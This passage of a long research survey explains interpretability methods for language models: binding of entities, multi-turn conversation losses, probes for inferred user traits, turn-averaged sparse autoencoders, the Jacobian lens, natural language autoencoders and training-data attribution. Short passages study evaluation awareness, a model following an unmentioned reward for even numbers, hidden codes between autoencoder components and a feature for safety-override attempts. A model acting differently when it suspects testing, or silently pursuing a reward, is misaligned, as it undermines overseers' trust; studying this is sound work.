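The model might also have said "pie" because the patch had copied a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed "pie" in the second prompt to "cod", a word missing from the first. The patched model did not answer "cod", although it did when they patched one layer later. So at the earlier layer the patch had copied a pointer rather than the answer itself, and nothing in the first prompt matched that pointer.

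With 20 groups of words in the prompt, the positional signal controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There it was vague, and often led to a neighbouring group. The researchers saw this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though they ran all ten of their tasks on only two of them. They summarised it in a formula for the score of the answer in group *i*:

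score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals pick out groups p, l and r respectively. N is a bell curve centred on p, and each square bracket equals 1 if the two numbers inside it match and 0 otherwise. In Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The older theory, in which position alone picks out one exact group, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from allowing position to be imprecise.

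When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list. They suggest this may be why models tend to overlook facts in the middle of long texts. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) reports that as a chat grows and attention has more text to cover, each earlier turn receives a smaller share of it on average, although a few specialised heads could still find the right turn.

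Users also change their minds. If someone asks for a cheap restaurant and later for an expensive one, the model has to use the newer request. *Lost with a Map* (2026), a study of eight models, found that old and updated requests can both remain accessible and influence what the model does. When a model fails in such cases, it has selected the wrong request rather than forgotten the new one.

### Traits the user never mentioned

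A model can also infer things about the user, but the accuracy of the probes in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) is weak evidence that Llama-2-Chat-13B did so. That paper trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that classifiers given only the words of the conversations did about as well. They scored 0.98 for age, the same as the probes, and 0.92 for gender, compared with the probes' 0.94. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had role-played the users, and their wording revealed the traits, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary.

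Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided this problem by training probes only on short introductions, such as a user saying they are 16 and have some questions. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user asked about food, drinks, hobbies or personality, sometimes mentioning items stereotypically linked to a group. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stereotypes could even outweigh what the user had said. When the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

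However, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" before each probe reading, so the probes measured what the model infers when prompted to guess. That inference may not be active while the model writes a recipe. The replies are better evidence that the inference affects what the model writes. When users asked directly about their traits, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when a user who had brought up stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

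Neplenbroek and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for one group to the activations. Steering towards the user's stated group made the models mention it more often, and very strong steering reduced the reply to the group's name, so changing the representation can change the reply. But steering towards "no information", which should have removed the stereotype, generally made the models mention the stereotyped group more often when asked for advice or stories. The probe had learned "no information" from bland greetings, so that direction may have had little to do with withholding a guess. The experiment doesn't show how much the models normally rely on these directions.

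### Tasks spread over several turns

Models do much worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. A model given all of this at once can work out that Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and would then have to abandon that answer.

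Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average when the task was split over several messages. Models that received the same pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their normal performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The researchers ran each task ten times. The score at the 90th percentile, which represents a good run, fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting a task over just two messages caused the same problem.

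Newer models lose somewhat less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same six kinds of task and found that scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested tool-using agents and found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of that drop may come from the grading, because the automatic judge had no access to the tool results from earlier requests.

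Training can recover most of the performance that models lose when a task is split across several messages, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used a model's behaviour on complete tasks to train the same model on split ones. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

### How much of the loss has an explanation

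Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying too much on their own earlier answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports the last point, since deleting a model's earlier replies partly restored its performance on split maths problems. In one case, the model invented a detail that carried over from turn to turn and led to a wrong answer.

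Li and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss in their five models. The rise was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. It helped a lot when models chose software commands but made them worse at writing code, perhaps because their earlier drafts contained useful work.

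Failure to retrieve earlier messages also can't explain the whole loss. When the user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77, but it scored 91 when the same list was the only message. The restated list meant the model didn't need to retrieve anything from earlier turns, so the remaining 14 points probably come from the effect of the earlier conversation, including the model's own mistakes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer another explanation, that the model misjudges what the user wants but loses no ability. This fits the finding that good runs still score fairly well.

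These explanations all concern the conversation's text, and there is much less evidence about the model's components. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) points to attention from a model's current turn to matching places in its earlier turns. Copying heads produce this kind of pattern and could carry old mistakes forward. Models trained in a way that reduced this attention also performed better, but the paper doesn't claim to prove that the reduction caused the improvement.

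Li and colleagues studied Qwen3-14B's internal activations by replacing one earlier reply at a time and comparing replacements that improved the final answer with those that made no difference. The helpful ones changed the residual stream at later user messages slightly more. If that change produced the improvement, patching the original activations back in should have undone the improvement, but the results were too uncertain to tell. Attention to earlier replies shifted in one kind of task but not in others. Some internal causes are therefore plausible, but none of these studies measures how much of the loss comes from particular heads or neurons.

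### Describing a whole turn

Conversations are hard to attribute because they involve so many feature activations. With a sparse autoencoder that allows 128 active features per token, a 300-token turn has about 38,400 feature activations at a single layer, and many of them only mark a particular word or piece of syntax. The directions that researchers rely on can also shift. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that representations of factuality changed during a chat, then partly changed back when the model had to criticise its earlier replies. A probe that works early in a conversation may therefore give misleading readings later.

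In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a way to reduce the number of features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give the details. They average the residual stream over all n tokens in a turn,

x̄ = (1/n) · Σ x(t),

and train a sparse autoencoder on the average instead of on single tokens. Topic and tone affect many tokens and survive the averaging, while details of individual words mostly cancel out. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, an attribution graph over four layers would start with about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

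The researchers compared the two kinds of autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using Claude to label the features and judge the results. Given only a list of feature labels, Claude picked the right turn from ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often refer to distinctive words. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary, or 80% according to the full paper. In one example, Qwen had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary features identified digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged one identified wrong answers to this kind of puzzle.

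The judge's preference depends on how the researchers prompt it. When they supplied the first words of its answer, a common way to control the format, its choices fell to chance. A smaller judge preferred the turn-averaged features with or without those words.

Der and colleagues also built an attribution graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. They selected this path by hand from a single conversation. In a test on 300 conversations, the graphs' links agreed with the effects of interventions, but less closely than links between ordinary features did, and the agreement weakened as conversations grew longer.

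Averaging also discards information a researcher would need to explain a particular word. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged autoencoder to reconstruct single tokens, its error was 1.8, compared with 1 for a reconstruction of all zeros. The autoencoder might help a researcher find which turn caused a mistake in a reply, but it would probably blur the information that links Ann to the key and Joe to the map.

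## Turning internal states into words

Patching and steering produce numbers, and sparse autoencoders produce features that someone still has to label. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation directly into words. Natural language autoencoders, released in May, describe an activation in a few short paragraphs. The Jacobian lens, released in July, produces only a ranked list of tokens, but it is simpler and leaves less room for made-up details.

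### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is unreliable in middle layers, which store information in a different form from the last layer. The lens introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for the difference by measuring what later layers usually do with an activation.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. This alters the final layer at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in the final layer changes with each number at layer ℓ. On a single prompt, these rates partly reflect what the model happens to be doing with the information there. The researchers therefore averaged them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards:

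J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this average and then continue as the model does after its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The top tokens are words that such an activation tends to make the model write, either next or later in the text.

The Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens if J(ℓ) left h unchanged. For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the score for "spider" equals the second, and the activation is (3, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. But if raising the first number by 1 usually raises the second by 0.5 in the final layer, the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 1.5.

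Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components, the answer changed to "6". They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer implied by the swap became the most likely one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

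Because the tuned lens imitates the final output, it tended to show the answer early and skip the intermediate steps. The logit lens found much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in later layers but was less reliable in earlier ones.

A list of tokens shows a concept that needs several tokens only in pieces, so "blackmail" appears as "black". The list also doesn't show how its words are related. For the message about Ann's key and Joe's map, it might contain both names and both objects without showing who has which. In the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the lens fails to read.

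### Removing the J-space

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a vector at every layer. The researchers define "J-space" as everything one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. At any layer, J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

The J-space has far more influence than its size suggests. For 90 questions with an unstated step, the researchers computed a vector for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space at later layers. The lens selects these directions for their effect on the words the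 model writes, so their role in unstated steps is less obvious.

The researchers then ablated the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was likely to write next, so that they would not simply delete its answer.

Even with the heaviest ablation, Sonnet 4.5 was almost as good as before at judging sentiment, recognising acceptable sentences, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries, analogies, trivia answers and sonnets fell well below the standard of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them internally.

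The researchers conclude that the model can read and classify text without the J-space, but needs it to reason or write from something it has inferred. This may read too much into the translation result. The ablation spared only likely next tokens, so it may have removed words the model needed a little later in the translation. That would harm translation even if translating required no reasoning.

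### Language names and multilingual concepts

One experiment separates recognising a language from writing in it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, followed by a question or an instruction, and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" components at the tokens of the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage, and it could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar for eight passages.

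"Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, but it affected only some of the answers. So if a model replies in Spanish and the lens shows "Spanish", the label may have had nothing to do with the choice of language. The experiment doesn't show what kept the text in Spanish. The researchers made the swap only at the question, so the model still had plenty of Spanish in the passage to continue from.

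In another example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"). In the middle layers, the lens listed "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer, "大". When the researchers replaced the components for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to "长" ("long"). The model evidently used these components to answer in Chinese. As with the invented example of the flower, their English labels don't prove that the model was thinking in English, and the result fits the biased-hub view at least as well as the English-pivot view.

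The lens can also be applied to the model's components instead of its activations, to show what a component responds to and what it adds. The researchers did this for three transcoder features involved in translation into French. One responds to "water", "água", "eau" and similar words, as well as common French words such as "avec" and "dans". It adds "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The other two respond to signs of French combined with love or games, and add the beginnings of "amour" and "jeu" respectively.

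These features look like the missing step between a concept carried by attention heads and a French word. But they are three selected examples, and the researchers identified their roles from the weights without measuring how much translation depends on them.

### Reactions before the reply

The J-space already exists in base models, but post-training changes what it contains while the model reads a user's message. An assistant doesn't have to predict the user's next word, as a base model does, because the user supplies it. The positions in the user's message may therefore become free for preparing a reply.

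The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions on a message from someone who has taken Tylenol and says all the pain is gone. At the word "is", the post-trained model's readings included "unsafe" and "dangerous" when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, and "safe" when it was 1,000 mg. The base model's readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

In 26 prompts about bereavement, hazards or an answer the model had to keep secret, the base and post-trained models gave similar replies, but the relevant words usually appeared in the base model only once the assistant's turn began. When the post-trained model was playing another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of the assistant's turn, but they never ranked highly in the base model on the same conversations.

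This may be why an experiment that patches only the end of a prompt could miss part of what shapes an assistant's reply. But the comparison relied only on readings, so it doesn't show that the replies depended on these early reactions.

The paper takes its title from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss the parallels and the differences, such as a model's lack of a body and a lasting memory of events. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports an independent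 replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the evidence doesn't rest entirely on Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtain whole sentences by training two more language models. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. It is prompted to describe an activation, which replaces one token's vector in the prompt. The reconstructor is a shortened copy trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation should be further from the original.

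Training minimises the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the original activation, z is the description that the verbaliser wrote for it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor built. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The researchers report the proportion of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1, and the reconstructions have an average error of 0.3, the autoencoder explains 0.7 of the variance. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained between 0.6 and 0.8.

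This loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into nonsense while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance before reinforcement learning began. An additional penalty helped keep the text readable.

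Opus 4.5 received only the text, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained. Their style, short paragraphs on separate topics, persisted through the rest of the training.

The two models might still have developed a private code that hides information in the choice or order of words. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The test doesn't show whether the descriptions are true, because paraphrasing them preserves any false claims they contain.

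### Steering with an edited description

If a description captures something the model uses, editing it should make it possible to change the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then steered the model at the line break, again setting the added vector's length as a fraction α of the activation's:

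h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%, and some of the lines were odd, such as one with "a mouse in a house of a cat". When they replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the output didn't change. The direction can therefore influence the rhyme, but the description doesn't capture everything the model needs to plan one.

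The edit also contained the word "mouse", so it might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The developer's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that the model would be penalised for even numbers. Steering with the resulting direction produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit named no particular number, so this is better evidence that the description had captured why the model chose even numbers. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

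### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often by having Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were right much more often than claims about specifics.

| Type of claim | Invented example | Share that fit the text |
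|---|---|---|
| Theme | The passage is about Korean history | 64% |
| Person, place or other named thing | It mentions a particular king | 28% |
| Detail | It quotes a particular sentence | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the subject. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements.

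These checks cover only claims about the text. Researchers usually want to know something the text can't settle, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this indirectly by varying how much conversations looked like tests. Testing came up more often in descriptions from evaluations than in those from ordinary coding sessions, and generally came up less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to look more realistic.

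The Jacobian lens gives partial confirmation. Its developers scored about 800 positions in Opus 4.6's conversations by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. When a position where the description had signalled awareness of a test was paired with one where it hadn't, the first scored higher about 85% of the time. Two quite different methods thus found related information in the same activations. However, both may be responding to text that looks artificial rather than to a belief that someone is testing the model.

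The verbaliser's descriptions and the lens don't always agree. In one case, Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian at early positions where the lens showed no sign of it. The lens may have missed a concept that its single tokens couldn't express, or the verbaliser may have inferred more than the activation contained, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

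### Starting from false descriptions

Because training starts from Claude's guesses, the final descriptions might reflect those guesses more than the activations. Other researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's released training code.

The researchers first added irrelevant material to the summaries. When every summary ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 steps. When they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries, this theme almost disappeared too. The descriptions have a length limit, and remarks about Carthage use up space without helping to rebuild an activation.

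The researchers then asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false. An autoencoder trained on these explained 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for one trained on normal summaries. Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated this difference. To test whether the reinforcement learning had also made the descriptions more truthful, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims about 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it fitted the text.

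| Starting summaries | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This shows that a description can be false even when the activation can be rebuilt from it. A false description can still be informative if it is false in a consistent way. If the verbaliser always wrote "dogs" for texts about cats and "cats" for texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to swap the two.

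A few true details might also be enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last words correctly. A separate autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, still reached 0.67.

The experiment doesn't show that descriptions of larger models are equally unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, fairly old model, and the researchers trained on only 20,000 documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (0.61), but far more of its claims fitted the text. The two studies used different judges and scoring rules, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Reinforcement learning also made the normal descriptions less plausible in Qwen. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and the descriptions became more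 useful for predicting known facts about the activations.

The steering results also hold, since they depend on what happens when researchers change the model, not on how well the autoencoder rebuilds an activation. But in Qwen, the normal start produced about ten times as many plausible claims as the false start, though both rebuilt activations about equally well. Much of the truth in those descriptions therefore came from Claude's summaries of the text. Repeating the false start on a model as large as Opus 4.6 would show whether this is also true at that size.

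## Tracing an ability or a reply to training data

Researchers use patching, probes and lenses to examine a finished model. To find out why a model became able to translate or picked up an odd habit, they have to look at the text it learned from. To study translation, they have retrained small models on altered data. Retraining a large model to explain a single reply usually costs too much, so they estimate which training text influenced the reply or look for clues to its origin.

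### Translations included by accident

Early large language models could translate even though their developers had not deliberately trained them on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) checked whether the training data for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, contained translations anyway. They used software to find passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then searched these for pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

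Only 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained a translated pair. Because the training set had 780 billion tokens, it still held more than 30 million pairs, with thousands for even the rarest languages. In a sample of 100 English–French passages, about a fifth contained translations. Many of the others quoted foreign names or titles, or came from web pages where unrelated text in two languages appeared together.

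To test whether the translations mattered, the researchers trained smaller models on samples of the same data, some with the translations and some with other bilingual text in their place. The translations made up 0.5% of the training text. Without them, the score of a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU when it translated French, German, Italian and Spanish into English with no examples in the prompt. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The researchers did not retrain PaLM itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much PaLM's own translations depended on those in its training data.

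The pairs also helped the researchers find better prompts. In the training data, a label such as "French:" or "Français:" often came before a translation. When the prompt used the target language's native name, PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time, compared with 69% when it used the English name. Some of PaLM's apparent weakness at translating came from writing in the wrong language.

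### Pairs side by side and pairs split up

Pairing a sentence with its translation also gives the model more text in both languages, which might help even if the model never connected the two. *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) separated these effects by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on different arrangements of the same sentences. Most of the training text was English, with Indonesian and Chinese sentences spread through it. One version put each foreign sentence next to its English translation. A second shuffled the translations, so that an unrelated English sentence followed each foreign one. A third left out the translations. The table gives BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

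| Direction | No translations | Translations shuffled | Translations adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian | 2.49 | 3.31 | 31.80 |
| Indonesian to English | 9.75 | 13.90 | 33.66 |
| English to Chinese | 1.73 | 3.76 | 23.21 |
| Chinese to English | 4.25 | 2.69 | 12.51 |

Having the same content in both languages helped little unless the two texts were next to each other. The researchers trained each model only once, but most of these gaps are too large to be due to chance. The adjacent pairs also had labels such as "Chinese:" and "English:", which are common in translation prompts, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the task.

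The order of the training text mattered too. When all the pairs came at the start, the model lost its ability to translate once they ran out. When the last part of training contained only English-to-Indonesian pairs, the model scored 44.19 in that direction without examples in the prompt, but 0.07 from Indonesian to English, where a model with no added translations scored 1.52. If the pairs simply linked the two languages through a common representation, they should have helped in both directions. However, the one-way model often wrote nonsense when asked for anything else, so the final stage of training may have overwritten earlier abilities.

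Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed bilingual documents from ordinary web text. They trained twelve models with 1.35 billion parameters, each on English and one of French, German or Spanish. Removing every bilingual document, about 2% of the text, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the translations, about a seventh of those documents, raised it to 20.2. Putting back instead the documents that mix languages without translating, which were five times as common as the translations, raised it only to 12.4. Scores on tests of reasoning and general understanding hardly changed.

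The models trained without bilingual documents failed in two ways. When asked to translate from English to German, they wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for models trained on all the text. Otherwise, they mostly repeated the English. When they did write German, they lost details, for instance translating "kids" as "Familie" ("family"). Their German outputs scored 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the models trained on all the text.

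Measurements inside the models suggest why. Shao and colleagues took the vector for each word or sentence and checked whether the nearest vector in the other language belonged to its translation. In layer 6 of 24, removing the bilingual documents cut the success rate from 41% to 20% for words, but only from 61% to 56% for sentences. Separate texts in two languages seem to be enough for a model to represent the general meaning of sentences similarly in both, but not to learn exactly which words correspond.

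This is consistent with the experiment in which Llama became better at translating Xhosa without training on new translations, since its original training data had probably included many accidental translation pairs. But all these controlled tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect Briakou and colleagues found was smaller in larger models.

### How influence functions work

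Removing a whole class of documents can explain an ability. Explaining one reply may require estimating the effect of a single document, which is what influence functions are for. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The question is how the trained weights, and therefore the model's output, would change if the training set contained an extra copy of a document z. The method treats the extra copy as a tiny increase in the document's importance and assumes that the output changes in proportion:

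influence(z) = −∇fᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

L(z) is the model's error on the document, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a reply. Their gradients measure how each would change with the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight changes that would make the model worse at predicting the rest of its training text.

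Suppose a model has two weights and ∇L(z) is (−2, −2). Learning from the document alone would raise both weights equally. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them, dividing by the curvature gives changes of 0.2 and 2. If the reply's log-probability rises at a rate of 3 per unit of the first weight and 1 per unit of the second, the influence is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 2 = 2.6. In a training set of a million documents, one extra copy would raise the log-probability by about 2.6 millionths.

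For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore treated each layer separately and approximated its part of H with two much smaller matrices. They included only the weights of the neuron layers, so their estimates leave out the attention heads, which translation depends on. They also searched only a fraction of the training text and didn't cover post-training.

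The formula also assumes that training has brought the error to a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Its estimate is closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished weights than to the result of retraining from the start. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. If a model formed its translation heads after seeing its first million translated pairs, the method might underestimate those pairs' influence.

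### What the estimates found

To see whether influence crosses languages, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages that most influenced a model's reply to an English prompt. They measured the same passages' influence when the prompt and reply were translated into Korean and Turkish. In a model with 810 million parameters, the passages had almost no influence on the translated versions. The influence grew with each larger model, up to 52 billion parameters. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku shows more overlap between languages than a smaller model does, but the influence result rests on only two prompts.

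The order of phrases also mattered, since a training passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Qorib and colleagues' one-way models showed a similar asymmetry after actual training, so the effect of order is less likely to come from a flaw in the estimate.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence on a typical reply, but each passage has far too little influence for the model to be reciting it. A list of the most influential passages is therefore better evidence of the kind of text the model learned from than of a particular source for the reply.

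### Newer methods and how to judge them

Software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) makes attribution easier to run on large models, and researchers have tried several ways to avoid the heavy computation H requires. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts one copy of the model to make a reply more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks training examples by how much the model's error on them changes.

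*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages whose internal representations most resemble the reply's. The system does not estimate what caused the reply, because calculating the inverse of H is impractical at that scale. For "Le chat dort", it might retrieve passages about sleeping cats whether or not the model learned the word "dort" from them.

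Researchers disagree about how to judge attribution methods. Some check whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, and others whether it ranks documents known to support a fact near the top. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks conflict, and differ in too many ways to identify the cause. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing examples or changing their weight.

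The choice of method can therefore determine which data gets the credit or blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes testing attribution by whether it helps developers make better decisions about pretraining data.

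### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to a likely source in the training data without using influence functions. They started with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words.

One of the prompts concerned self-harm and mentioned vodka, and Claude replied in Russian. Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word was not necessary for the switch. The descriptions had already mentioned Russian at words before "vodka", and they suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian.

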